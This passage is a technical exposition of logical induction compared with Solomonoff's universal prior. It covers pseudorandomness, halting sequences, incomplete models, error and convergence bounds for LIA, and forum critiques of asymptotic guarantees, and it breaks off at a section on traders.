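If the time limit accounts for computability, the rivals still differ in what they must do. A component of M has to forecast every bit, while a trader may ignore most sentences. Garrabrant's *subsequence induction*, a time-bounded mixture, removes this difference too by letting its programs decline to forecast.

The algorithm treats a program that gives no forecast as if it had repeated the mixture's own forecast. Adding copies of an average to the numbers being averaged does not change the average, so the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts that the programs did give. One program always gives a forecast, so this average is always defined.

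When the bit arrives, each program's weight is multiplied by the ratio of the probability it gave that bit to the mixture's probability for the bit. This ratio is 1 for a program that skipped the bit, so its weight stays the same.

Dominance now holds on parts of the sequence. Let w be a program's starting weight. Over the whole sequence, the mixture's probability is at least w times the program's, with the mixture's forecasts filling the program's gaps. On the skipped bits the two sets of forecasts are identical and cancel. What remains is

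(mixture's probability for the forecast bits) ≥ w · (program's probability for the forecast bits),

where each side multiplies together the probabilities for just those bits that the program chose to forecast.

In the earlier sequence where every second bit repeats the previous one, a program can forecast the repeated bits with certainty and skip the rest. If its starting weight is 2^(−20), the mixture's total logarithmic loss on all the repeated bits is at most 20 bits, whatever the other bits are. The same holds for any set of positions that a program can recognise within the time limit.

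The algorithm is close to a market. The mixture's forecast is like a price, and a program that skips a bit is like a trader who sees no reason to bet against that price. But the weights used for each forecast depend on the correct answers to all the earlier questions. When the bits are the results of long calculations, the algorithm therefore works only if it has time to finish the earlier calculations before it forecasts the next result, which is a severe restriction for mathematics. LIA avoids this restriction because its traders can hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled.

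### Other limits on running time

The polynomial-time limit on traders determines which patterns a logical inductor has to learn. A stricter limit permits a faster market, but that market could keep losing money to traders that need more time. A looser limit protects the market against more traders but requires a slower market. If traders may use exponential time, a market they cannot exploit must take more than exponential time to price χ_n, by the same argument as before.

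The classes are more closely connected than this suggests. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders becomes one for exponential-time traders if one reads both its prices and the deductive process only on certain days. The nth of these days is day 2^(2ⁿ), so the sequence begins 4, 16, 256, 65,536.

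To see why, suppose that some exponential-time trader exploits this thinned-out market, taking 2^(n³) steps to write its nth order. A second trader can place the same orders in the original market on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and do nothing on the days between. At n = 10, the order takes 2^1000 steps and the day number is 2^1024. From then on, the number of steps is smaller than the day number, so the second trader runs in polynomial time. It would exploit the original market, but no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor. The same argument works for any exponent in place of 3, though the number of steps may fall below the day number at a different n.

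The reverse does not hold, because a market may resist exponential-time traders on the selected days but have absurd prices on all the others, and its prices might not converge.

Changing the complexity class is therefore partly a change in how far apart the market's days are spaced. A polynomial-time inductor may not learn until day 2^1024 what an exponential-time inductor must have learned by its tenth day. Spacing the days further apart brings in slower traders, but no computable schedule brings in all computable traders, because the resulting market would itself be computable. A trader with enough time could calculate its prices and bet on the sentences that refer to them.

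## What changes when the facts are logical

One can apply M to mathematics by putting sentences in order and writing a 1 for each true sentence and a 0 for each false one. The result is a sequence of bits like any other, so the limits on M's errors still hold. These limits can be small even when nobody could work out the answers in the lifetime of the universe. Logical induction's guarantees about the same sentences are weaker, but a program can meet them.

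### Short programs that run for a long time

A short program computes the binary digits of π. If it is 1,000 bits long, M's total error over the infinite sequence is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, plus a machine constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this limit for every computable sequence.

The limit is hardly larger for digits that nobody could ever calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 and Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3. For each n, take the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7". A program that computes these answers one by one is only a little longer than the program for π. If this longer program takes 1,100 bits, M's total error on all the answers is at most about 762, plus the constant.

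A logical inductor has to price the nth of these sentences on day n, when the deductive process may be nowhere near settling it. Its price on that day converges to 10 cents if no efficient method can pick out the true sentences better than chance. To make this condition exact, Garrabrant and colleagues use *weightings*. A weighting gives each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to infinity. An efficient program must produce them, either as numbers or as continuous formulas in the market's prices. Let t_i be 1 if the ith sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A sequence of sentences, each of which the theory can settle, is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if

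(w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n) → p

for every such weighting. The theorem is that P_n(φ_n) then converges to p for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.

To see why, suppose p is 10% and the price were below 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy at those prices, with the usual ramp, and hold at most one unsettled share at a time. Its purchase sizes form a permitted weighting, so in the long run 10% of its shares pay out, and it makes at least 2 cents per share on average. From some point on, the proportion that pays out stays above 9%. The trader's losses before that point are finite and its later profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. A trader could do the same by selling if the price were above 12 cents on infinitely many days.

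Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the Ackermann digits of π meet this condition. Independent coin tosses would meet it with probability 1.

A price of 10 cents is off by 0.1 for nine sentences in ten and by 0.9 for the other one, an average error of 0.18. The total error is about 1,800 after 10,000 sentences and keeps growing, while M's total never exceeds 762 plus the constant. But M stays within that limit by giving weight to a program that no computer could run long enough to produce its fourth answer.

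A related theorem limits how far a logical inductor's prices can lag behind its later prices. Suppose the price of each φ_n reaches at least 10 cents on day n or later. Then the price on day n is already at least 10 cents, minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit by buying φ_n on day n and selling it later at a higher price.

### No source to average over

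Solomonoff's theorem bounds the expected error, averaged over sequences drawn from a source μ. Arithmetic has no such source, since each digit of π has only one value. For a computable sequence, one can let μ put all its probability on the correct answers. But M's class contains no such μ for an uncomputable sequence of answers, so "expected error" has no direct meaning there.

If a trader pays 8 cents for a share in one of the π sentences, the logical induction criterion counts the 8 cents as a possible loss and the other 92 cents as a possible profit until the deductive process settles the sentence. It does not average the two outcomes, as one would for a bet on a coin of known bias.

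The choice of theory therefore matters more, because the theory determines which worlds remain plausible. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction cannot explain why anyone should trust a particular theory. They think we should trust a theory only if it makes money on the market.

Without a source, one can still compare prices with frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences it prices at 80 cents are true. Even this is difficult when answers come in clusters, as in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues. The first sentence is true if digit number Ack(1, 1) of π is even. The next 10 sentences are all true if digit number Ack(2, 2) is even, the next 100 if digit number Ack(3, 3) is even, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at about 50 cents. But the latest complete cluster contains about 90% of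 all the sentences so far. So at the end of each cluster, either at least 90% of the sentences have been true or at most about 10% have, and the average price is off by about 40 cents or more.

For sequences like this, the theorem on *recurring unbiasedness* guarantees only that the average difference between price and truth keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. Here it does so when a true cluster follows a false one, or the reverse. A more general version of the pseudorandomness theorem still gives the price of 50 cents. In that version, the sequence is tested only with weightings whose total weight between the day a question is asked and a set later day stays below a fixed bound, so a huge cluster counts for little more than a small one.

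The average difference does converge to zero if feedback comes in time. Suppose a weighting puts weight only on certain days, and a program can settle each of those days' sentences in a number of steps at most proportional to the next such day's number. A trader can then compute how its earlier bets turned out before it bets again. If it stakes a small fixed fraction of its money each time, it can never lose more than it started with, and a lasting bias in the prices would make its money grow without limit.

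The condition is demanding because the theorem adds anything new only when the days are far apart. If each day's number were the square of the previous one, an efficient trader could work out the answer on the day itself. If the sentence for day n takes 2ⁿ steps to settle, the days could be 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits.

A lack of bias is much easier to obtain in sequence prediction, where every answer arrives before the next forecast. Kusum proves a lack of bias for a version of Solomonoff induction with a *reflective oracle*. This oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same oracle, and can answer at random in borderline cases where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. The resulting predictor belongs to the class of predictors that it dominates.

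Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a rival that shifts all its forecasts slightly up or slightly down. The rival's forecasts are computable from the predictor's, so the rival is in the class too, and dominance limits its advantage to some number A. After W forecasts, the average bias is therefore at most A/(yW) + y, where y sets the size of the shift. With A = 700, y = 1/32 and a million forecasts, that is about 0.05. If W grows and y shrinks slowly enough, this bound falls to zero. The result holds for every sequence, including those with no computable source, so immediate feedback is enough to remove bias without a source distribution.

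### Which programs halt

M's forecast for the 100th bit depends on the first 99, but a deductive process seldom settles sentences in order. It may settle sentence 100 within a day, sentence 99 after a million years and sentence 98 never. It also outputs theorems such as "φ or ψ", which link two sentences without settling either.

Suppose, however, that M did receive every answer in order, for a sequence that no program can compute. An example is the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program, in some fixed numbering, eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. M predicts this sequence extremely well, because n and h, the number of halting programs among the first n, are enough to recover the first n answers. We can run all n programs side by side until h of them have halted, and then we know the rest never will.

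For the first million programs, h takes 20 bits to write, and the self-delimiting code described earlier needs 32 bits for the number one million. The total is 52 bits plus a fixed number for the instructions. M gives any string x at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(x)), a standard result that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) also use in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. M's total logarithmic loss on a million halting questions is therefore at most 52 bits plus a constant. The same limit applies to the number of times M gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less. For a billion questions, the limit is 72 plus a constant, and in general it grows like the logarithm of the number of questions, n.

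M's loss grows without limit, though. Suppose it stayed bounded, so that M's probability for the first n correct answers fell towards some positive limit, say 0.0010. Once this probability was below 0.0015, a program could decide every further halting question by approximating M from below. Adding the correct next bit would leave a probability of at least 0.0010, so the wrong bit would get at most 0.0005. The program would wait until its estimate for one of the two passed 0.0009, and that bit would be the correct one. No program can decide every halting question, so the probability must fall to zero and the loss can't stay bounded. The argument adapts one that Garrabrant and colleagues use for the completions of Peano arithmetic.

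M makes a few dozen serious errors on a million halting questions, but this accuracy does not solve logical uncertainty. It comes from programs that each assume a value of h, the number of the first n programs that halt, and wait for that many halts before printing answers. If the assumed value is too high, the program waits forever and prints nothing. If it is too low, the program stops waiting too early and gives at least one wrong answer. The program with the correct value may have to wait longer than any computable function of n, and approximating M requires waiting for that program. By the time it prints its answers, every one of the first n programs that will ever halt has done so, and one could have read the answers off those programs directly.

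M must also receive the correct answer to each question before the next one. If a program runs forever, there may be no proof that it does, in which case no deductive process can supply the answer.

### The universal prior applied to sentences

Because M assigns probabilities to whole sequences, one can condition it on a fact such as "the seventh bit is 1" without knowing the first six. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a post by cousin_it (2018) on the forum LessWrong, proposed a method based on this, starting from an older idea of Abram Demski's. The method numbers the sentences of arithmetic and searches through all proofs in order of length. Whenever the search proves sentence N, the method conditions M on the Nth bit being 1, and whenever the search refutes sentence N, it conditions M on that bit being 0. cousin_it expected M to pick up every computable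 regularity among the sentences and so to assign good probabilities to sentences long before the search proved or refuted them.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai described a program that would spoil this. It searches all proofs up to, say, 10^100 symbols long, prints the right bit for every sentence it settles, and tosses a coin for the rest. Because the program is short and agrees with everything the proof search has found, M would soon give most of its weight to it and to variants with other length limits. The program assigns probability 1/2 to any sentence without a short enough proof, even "digit number Ack(9, 9) of π is a 7".

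cousin_it suggested a prior that also penalizes running time. Charlie Steiner pointed out that rewarding speed alone favours a table that simply lists the answers. A table of N answers has a length proportional to N, whereas the shortest general program needs only about log N bits but runs for an uncomputably long time. A useful prior would have to favour something between the two, and nobody in the discussion worked out how to weigh length against time. Garrabrant and colleagues mention another obstacle. M's probability that the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic are all true falls to zero as n grows, so M's probabilities conditional on those axioms may behave badly.

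The belief that M picks up every computable regularity also turned out to lack a proof. cousin_it had assumed that if a prior gives a hypothesis positive probability and the data always agree with it, its probability must rise to 1, but dropped the assumption because of a small counterexample. In it, a prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two sources. The first prints 0 at every even position and tosses a coin at every odd one, while the second prints 0 at every odd position and tosses a coin at every even one. If the data are all 0s, the first source has probability 1/3 after each odd bit and 1/2 after each even bit. The mixture therefore always gives each even bit a 2/3 probability of being 0, even though the hypothesis that all even bits are 0 started with probability 1/2 and the data never contradicted it.

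Garrabrant gave a related example. Suppose every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Add to the mixture an uncomputable predictor that gets every odd bit right. Each odd bit doubles its weight relative to a predictor that assigns 50% to each odd bit and predicts the even bits correctly. After four odd bits it is 16 times ahead. If it then gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0, the error divides its weight by ten, so it is still ahead and can repeat this forever. In a market, adding traders of this kind would do no harm, because a trader that bets only on the even bits would take their money.

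cousin_it replied that this was a complaint about Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases where the prior gives the truth a probability of zero. Logic is such a case for a computable method, since none of its hypotheses can predict all of mathematics correctly.

Kosoy's objection led cousin_it to retract the post. Lattimore and colleagues had proved that one version of M learns to predict bits fixed by a rule when it has seen all the earlier bits. But mathematical relations often hold between two sentences that are both still open. No known result implied that M would give two future bits the same probability in advance if a rule made them equal. Kosoy considered the ability to learn such general patterns and the limits on computing time to be the main advantages of logical induction.

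### Patterns among theorems

The simplest pattern a logical inductor learns is that every sentence in a list is true. One such list contains the sentence "the slow program mentioned earlier outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" for each n. These sentences are quick to write, and running the program on input n proves the nth one, so they form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every such sequence, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to a dollar. They call this result *provability induction*.

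The proof is the same as for the trader that bets on equal pairs of bits, except that this trader waits for each share to settle before buying the next. The length of the wait does not matter. Even if the program needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps on input n, the price on day n is close to a dollar for all large enough n, although the confirmation arrives long after that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list of theorems to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs, and the market to G. H. Hardy, who checked them. Once enough of Ramanujan's claims had turned out to be true, Hardy could trust the next one before finding a proof.

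Pairing the nth sentence with day n is only a convention. If an efficient program lists φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, another efficient program lists just φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on. The theorem applies to that list too, so the price of φ_{n²} on day n also converges to a dollar.

Provability induction also covers some questions about halting. Suppose an efficient program lists programs that all halt. Running each one proves that it halts, so the price of "the nth program halts" converges to a dollar. If the listed programs all run forever, there may be no proofs that they do, and the price of "the nth program halts" need not fall to zero. But for any computable function f, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" falls to zero, because that sentence can be checked by running the program. M does better on the halting sequence only because it receives the true answers in order and has no time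 limit.

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction among proofs of at most f(n) symbols, however fast f grows. It learns the same about any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even a much stronger one. This partly answers Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, since a market based on one theory can come to assign high probability to another theory's proofs being free of contradiction up to a given length.

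The slow program's output varies with the input n, and there may be no quick way to tell whether it is 0, 1 or 2. But for each n, exactly one of the three sentences of the form "the program outputs 0 on input n" is true, so their prices on day n should add up to a dollar. If they add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and keep 10 cents, whichever output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum converges to a dollar. The prices reflect this relation long before they settle on any of the three answers, and Kosoy found this kind of pattern missing from the results on M.

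The general theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence of linear relations whose coefficients stay within a fixed bound. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices add up to nearly $3. If an error from a second program always implies that the first will output 0, then the price of "the first program outputs 0 on input n" can be lower than the price of "the second program gives an error on input n" only by an amount that shrinks to zero. The prices within a group may move a great deal as one sentence is refuted or another gains support, but they satisfy the relation more and more closely.

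These relations alone do not determine which sentences are true. For example, prices of 33⅓ cents each satisfy the relation among the three outputs. If one output is more common than the others and nothing else about the answers is predictable, the theorem on pseudorandom sequences implies that the prices converge to the actual frequencies.

### Experts that describe part of the world

A relation between sentences is a partial description, meaning that it excludes some possibilities without giving probabilities for the rest. Partial descriptions also help predict observations. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a program learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule for classifying a video file may be simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex. The usual limit on M's errors depends on the combined complexity of the rule and the distribution.

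Kosoy represents a partial description as an *incomplete model*, a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. When the data are bits, an incomplete model can give an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1. The interval from 0 to 1 rules out no probability, and an interval that contains a single number is an ordinary forecast.

A gambler can use an incomplete model to bet much as a trader does. Suppose the model requires a probability of at least 70% and the forecaster announces 50%. A gambler who buys a share at that price gains at least 20 cents on average under every distribution in the model, so the gambler does not need to know which one is true. Kosoy's version of LIA, described earlier, keeps such gamblers from making unlimited profits at limited risk. For a countable family of models that meet certain conditions, the main theorem,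 as Kusum summarizes it, gives a forecaster whose probabilities converge, with probability 1, to every model that contains the true distribution.

M itself can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it, although normalised M learns every computable rule of this kind. According to Bauwens and Kuznetsov, the probability missing from the correct bit is assigned to programs that print no further bits. Normalised M divides that probability between the two possible next bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence on which M fails, using M's own forecasts to set the bits that the rule leaves free.

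One of their results concerns logical facts directly. It is about a sequence that lists a program that prints at least one bit, then the first bit it prints, then another such program and its first bit, and so on. The choice of programs can be as irregular as we like. Normalised M still learns to predict each program's first bit, because running the program is a computable way to determine that bit. Again, M's success does not depend on how long the programs run.

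The 2011 proof relied on a theorem known only from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. They give a new proof, which also shows that if the rule has a k-bit program, the squared errors on the bits it fixes add up to at most a constant times k⁴ · 2^(2k). For k = 20, that is about 1.8 × 10^17 times the constant, compared with 13.9 for a complete source of 20 bits. The unsquared errors need not have a finite sum. For some rules, their sum over N bits can grow almost as fast as the logarithm of N.

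Classification is much easier. Suppose a k-bit program assigns each item a label of 0 or 1 within a fixed computable time limit. The total squared error on the labels is then at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, whatever the items are, and the time limit affects only the constant.

Kusum's predictor does better still, with the help of its oracle. For an incomplete model that gives a lower and an upper bound on each next-bit probability, take the squared distance between the forecast and the permitted interval. The expected total of these squared distances is at most

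½ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length of the shortest program for the two bounds and C is a constant. For a model of 20 bits, this comes to about 7 plus a constant. The proof uses a rival that copies the predictor's forecast when it lies inside the interval and moves it to the nearest endpoint when it does not. The rival needs no theory of the unexplained part of the world, because it borrows the predictor's own forecasts there. The oracle makes this possible by placing such rivals in the class that the predictor dominates.

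Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalised M also learns rules that give probabilities for some bits instead of fixing them, such as "every second bit is 1 with probability 70%". Kusum's theorem shows that the reflective predictor learns such rules, but it doesn't settle the question for normalised M.

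## How long a logical inductor can stay wrong

Logical induction's theorems about patterns describe the price of the nth sentence on day n as n grows without limit, but they don't give a day by which any price must be right. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a sequence of theorems "in a timely manner" if, for every margin ε, there is a day N after which the price of the nth theorem on day n stays within ε of a dollar. They set no limit on N, warn that it may be very large, and list poor convergence bounds among their algorithm's drawbacks.

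### Ruined days

If you change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor, as in the earlier example where "1+1=2" had a price of zero for 1,000 days. Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, in which every sentence has a price of zero on day 23.

The criterion therefore cannot set an advance limit on the total error over a sequence of theorems. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, we can alter LIA so that the nth theorem has a price of zero on day n for the first million days. The altered market is still a logical inductor, but its errors on the sequence add up to at least a million. By contrast, M's limit of K ln 2 depends only on the complexity of the source.

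A logical inductor cannot set every price to zero on infinitely many days. If it did so on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, a trader could collect a free share of "1+1=2" on each of them, and the trader's profit would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor keeps what it has learned. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the nth theorem's lowest price from day n onward converges to a dollar as n grows.

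### No computable deadline

No program can calculate how long to run LIA before trusting its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic. They show that no computable function can take every sentence φ and margin ε and return a day such that, if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day.

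The proof uses f to build a procedure that decides which sentences are theorems. Given a sentence φ, the procedure runs two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search through the prices finds nothing, because f is supposed to rule out such a day. If φ is not a theorem, there is no proof to find, but the limit price of φ is below a dollar. If it were a dollar, a trader could exploit the market by selling φ at ever higher prices, just as the trader described earlier buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents and so on. If the limit is 97 cents, the price eventually stays below 98 cents, and the search through the prices succeeds with b = 50.

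Exactly one search therefore succeeds, and from it we learn whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence of Peano arithmetic, so f is not computable.

The proof requires f to return a day for every sentence, whether or not the sentence is a theorem. It doesn't rule out a function that searches for a proof of φ and returns a day only after finding one. But such a function wouldn't help us decide whether to trust a price before φ is proved.

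### Errors when proofs arrive the next day

A limit on the number of errors is possible even without a deadline. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and suppose the deductive process settles each one by the next day, so that φ_n is true in every world plausible on day n + 1. A trader buys one share of φ_n on day n at the price p_n. Only the newest share is ever unsettled, so the trader's net worth in the worst plausible world is

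(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_{n−1}) − p_n.

This net worth is never below −$1. In plausible worlds where φ_n is also true, the last term is 1 − p_n instead of −p_n, and the net worth is the sum of the market's errors so far. If that sum grew without limit, the trader would exploit the market. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the inductor's total error on such a sequence is finite.

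For LIA, the profit limit of 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars, for trader number k with a budget of b dollars, gives a numerical bound on this total. The trader's net worth falls to exactly −$1 if the first theorem it buys costs a full dollar. Budgeter cancels a trader's later orders once its net worth reaches −b, so a budget of $1 may be too small, and the calculation needs b = 2. If this is trader number 20, the limit is 3 · 2²², or about $12.6 million. The errors from day 20 onwards therefore add up to less than 12.6 million. Each price of 90 cents or less earns the trader at least 10 cents, so the price can be that low on at most about 126 million days.

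### Reinvesting the winnings

The limit is so high because the trader never raises its stake. Suppose instead that trader number 20 starts on day 20 with one dollar, and that whenever the day's theorem costs 90 cents or less, it spends all its money on shares. At 90 cents, a dollar buys 1.11 shares, which are worth $1.11 the next day. Each round therefore multiplies the trader's money by at least 1/0.9. In the worst plausible world it loses only the dollar it started with, so a budget of $2 is enough. After r rounds, its profit limit gives

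(1/0.9)^r − 1 < 3 · 2²²,

so r is at most 155.

For trader number k with a budget of b, taking logarithms gives a limit of about

((k + b) ln 2 + ln 3) / 0.105,

or roughly 6.6 rounds for each unit of k + b, plus about ten. The profit limit is exponential in k + b, but reinvested money also grows exponentially, so the number of rounds is roughly proportional to k + b. The limit on M's total error is proportional to K for a similar reason, since M's probabilities for successive bits also multiply.

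The rule of spending everything at 90 cents and nothing at 90.1 cents breaks the continuity requirement. A permitted trader could spend everything at 90 cents or less, then steadily reduce the proportion it spends to zero as the price rises from 90 to 91 cents. Since every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, these smaller purchases also make money, and the limit of 155 days at 90 cents or less still holds.

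The trader can also drop the threshold and invest every day. To spend all its money w at a price p, it would buy w/p shares, but a trader's formula may not divide by a price that could be zero. It can buy w/max(p, ½) shares instead, which means spending only part of its money when the price is below 50 cents. Its money then grows each day by a factor of at least e^(1−p), where 1 − p is the market's error. Multiplying these factors adds up the errors in the exponent, so

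(1 − p₂₀) + (1 − p₂₁) + (1 − p₂₂) + … ≤ ln(3 · 2²² + 1) ≈ 16.3.

M's limit for a deterministic source with a 20-bit program is 13.9. LIA's limit is close to this, but its 20 is a position in a list, not a program length. LIA's limit also leaves out the first 19 days, which can add as much as 19 to the total.

Staking everything is safe only because all the sentences are theorems. Suppose instead that 19 of every 20 sentences are true and the price is always 90 cents. The first false sentence would ruin a trader that had staked all its money. A trader that stakes half its money each day gains 5.6% on a true sentence and loses half on a false one, so its money grows by about 40% every 20 days. Such prices could last for about 980 days before the trader reached its profit limit. The average daily growth in the logarithm of its money is the relative entropy between the frequency of true sentences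 and the price, the same measure used to bound M's errors when the source involves chance.

### Waiting for proofs

These limits are much weaker if proofs take longer to arrive. Suppose the deductive process settles φ_n only on day 2n. A trader that spends all its money on day n must wait until day 2n to buy again. If it starts on day 1, it buys on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its 155th round ends on day 2^155, a 47-digit number. If it starts on day 20, each date is twenty times later. The market could price every new theorem at 90 cents throughout that time, and the trader would profit from only 155 of these errors.

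Spreading the money over many theorems does not help, because each dollar still comes back only when the day number has doubled. Buying later need not help either. A trader that bought φ_n on day 2n − 1 would have its money back the next day, so the price of φ_n must be close to a dollar by then, but it can rise gradually from day n to day 2n, like the price of a bond nearing maturity. If the prices of all the unsettled theorems grow at the same rate on any given day, a trader's money still grows by only a ninth each time the day number doubles, whichever theorems it holds.

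With such delays, the total error can be infinite even if the prices converge to a dollar. Suppose that for each m ≥ 2, a new theorem between day 2^m and day 2^(m+1) costs about 1/m² less than a dollar, and its price then climbs gradually as before. In each period, a trader's money grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 1/m²). These factors multiply to 2, so a trader that deals only in these theorems can roughly double its money but never exploit the market. The errors in each period add up to about 2^m/m², which is about 2,600 for m = 20 and grows without limit.

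With longer delays, a trader can complete very few rounds. If the deductive process settles φ_n only on day 2ⁿ, a trader that starts on day 1 finishes its fourth round on day 65,536 and its fifth on day 2^65,536. Provability induction still holds, because it guarantees convergence without bounding how long it takes.

The trader's checks on whether its shares have been settled can add to the delay. If the trader spends at most n steps per check on day n, a check that takes a billion steps cannot succeed before day one billion, even if the deductive process published the theorem on day 10.

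### Are asymptotic guarantees enough?

In an online discussion with Kosoy, a critic posting as IAFF User 240 argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak to identify algorithms that work well in finite time. The criterion determines whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not how quickly the market corrects the prices it exploits. The critic also objected that the theorems apply to one trader at a time. For each trader, there may be a day after which the market has nearly removed its opportunity, but there need not be one day by which this has happened for all traders, because LIA includes only finitely many of them on any given day.

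IAFF User 240 compared this with two ways of finding a number at which a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the function to move closer to the answer. The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tests them one by one. Both eventually get as close to the answer as one likes, but only Newton's method does what people want from a convergent method.

The critic was objecting to LIA's list of traders, where the trader that would correct a certain error may not be reached for a very long time. The comparison fits MarketMaker almost literally, since it tests lists of rational prices one by one, but that search finishes within the day and finds prices that meet a known tolerance.

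The objection is correct about the criterion, as the ruined markets show. For another example, if LIA stopped admitting new traders after trader number 10^100, its prices for the first 10^100 days would be the same, but it would no longer be a logical inductor. MarketMaker gives a price of zero to any sentence that no admitted trader deals in, so a new trader could get shares in such theorems for nothing every day. Therefore, no finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor.

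Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that logical induction should be read as a proof that certain goals are achievable at all. This is a good reason to find the theorem interesting, but it does not make the prices on any particular day more trustworthy. Later work can often add an explicit convergence rate to an asymptotic result, but no computable function gives such a rate for the prices of all theorems.

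Kosoy's stronger reply was that the construction guarantees more than the criterion requires. It limits each gambler's profit at every finite time, if the gambler's losses by then have stayed within a given budget. Kosoy described this as a limit on the number of mistakes, not on the time to convergence, and compared it to the usual guarantees in online learning, the study of forecasters that predict repeatedly and learn from the results.

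This answers the objection for LIA when feedback is prompt, as the limits of 155 days and 16.3 units of error illustrate. The objection still applies to the criterion, because the ruined markets also satisfy it. IAFF User 240 had allowed for this, saying that the criterion plus some further condition might pick out a promising class of algorithms. The comparison with online learning is also weaker for mathematics, because the standard online learning guarantees assume that the forecaster learns each answer before making the next prediction.

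It is unfair to fault LIA in particular for lacking a single deadline. As Kosoy pointed out, no method can tell two hypotheses apart before they first disagree, and M can also make a serious error at an extremely late step. But M's total error is finite for every computable source, however late the errors occur, while the profit limit doesn't guarantee that LIA's total error is finite when proofs are slow.

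Another reply in the discussion was that no deadline could apply to every trader, because a trader may have facts built into its program. Suppose on some day the market has to price the possible values of three digits of π that are too far along for it to predict. It prices each of the 1,000 possibilities at about a tenth of a cent. Some trader has the right three digits written into its program and can multiply its money by about 1,000. There is a trader like this for every day, so any limit on profits has to depend on the trader, as LIA's does.

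The arbitrary order of the list is easier to fix. Kosoy suggested weighting each trader by 2 to the power of minus its program length, since simple patterns are more likely to matter. If the list were ordered by length but the weights still depended on position, the limit for a reinvesting trader with a 20-bit description would be about 6.9 million days with prices of 90 cents or less.

With the self-delimiting code described earlier, the same trader has a 32-bit code word and joins on day 32. With a budget of $2, its limit is 234 days at 90 cents or less. Such weights make the error limit proportional to the length of a description, as it is for M, which makes the comparison with testing fractions in an arbitrary order much weaker. But proofs don't arrive any sooner, so if the deductive process still settles φ_n on day 2n, a trader that starts on day 32 finishes its 234th round on day 2^239.

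## Where a logical inductor's limit dominates Solomonoff's mixture

LIA can misprice sentences for an astronomically long time, but its limit prices P_∞ do not depend on what happened on any particular day. These prices can also be used to predict bits, so they can be compared directly with Solomonoff's mixture M. On this task, P_∞ dominates M, but not vice versa.

### Bit strings as sentences

We add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language of the theory, where bₙ means "the nth bit is 1". The theory has no axioms about these symbols. The string 011 becomes the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃", and P_∞(011) is the limit price of that sentence.

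Limit prices are coherent, because a trader could profit repeatedly from any incoherence that persisted. So P_∞(x) = P_∞(x0) + P_∞(x1) for every string x, which makes P_∞ a measure, while M is only a semimeasure. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) explains that M has to be a semimeasure because no computable measure dominates all the computable measures, so the theory needs a larger class. P_∞ can be a measure because, like M, it is not computable.

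The deductive process never outputs anything about the bits, so every finite string stays true in some plausible world and no share in a string ever pays out. Observations come in only afterwards, through conditioning. Once the string x has appeared, the forecast that the next bit is a 1 is P_∞(x1)/P_∞(x), just as M's forecast is M(x1)/M(x).

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that

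P_∞(x) ≥ C · M(x), for every finite string x.

A market with no data can match a predictor designed to learn from data because the theorem compares two priors, and M(x) is also fixed before any data arrive. A prior that gives too little probability to some strings is a market in which those strings are priced too low.

### Traders that buy what is too cheap

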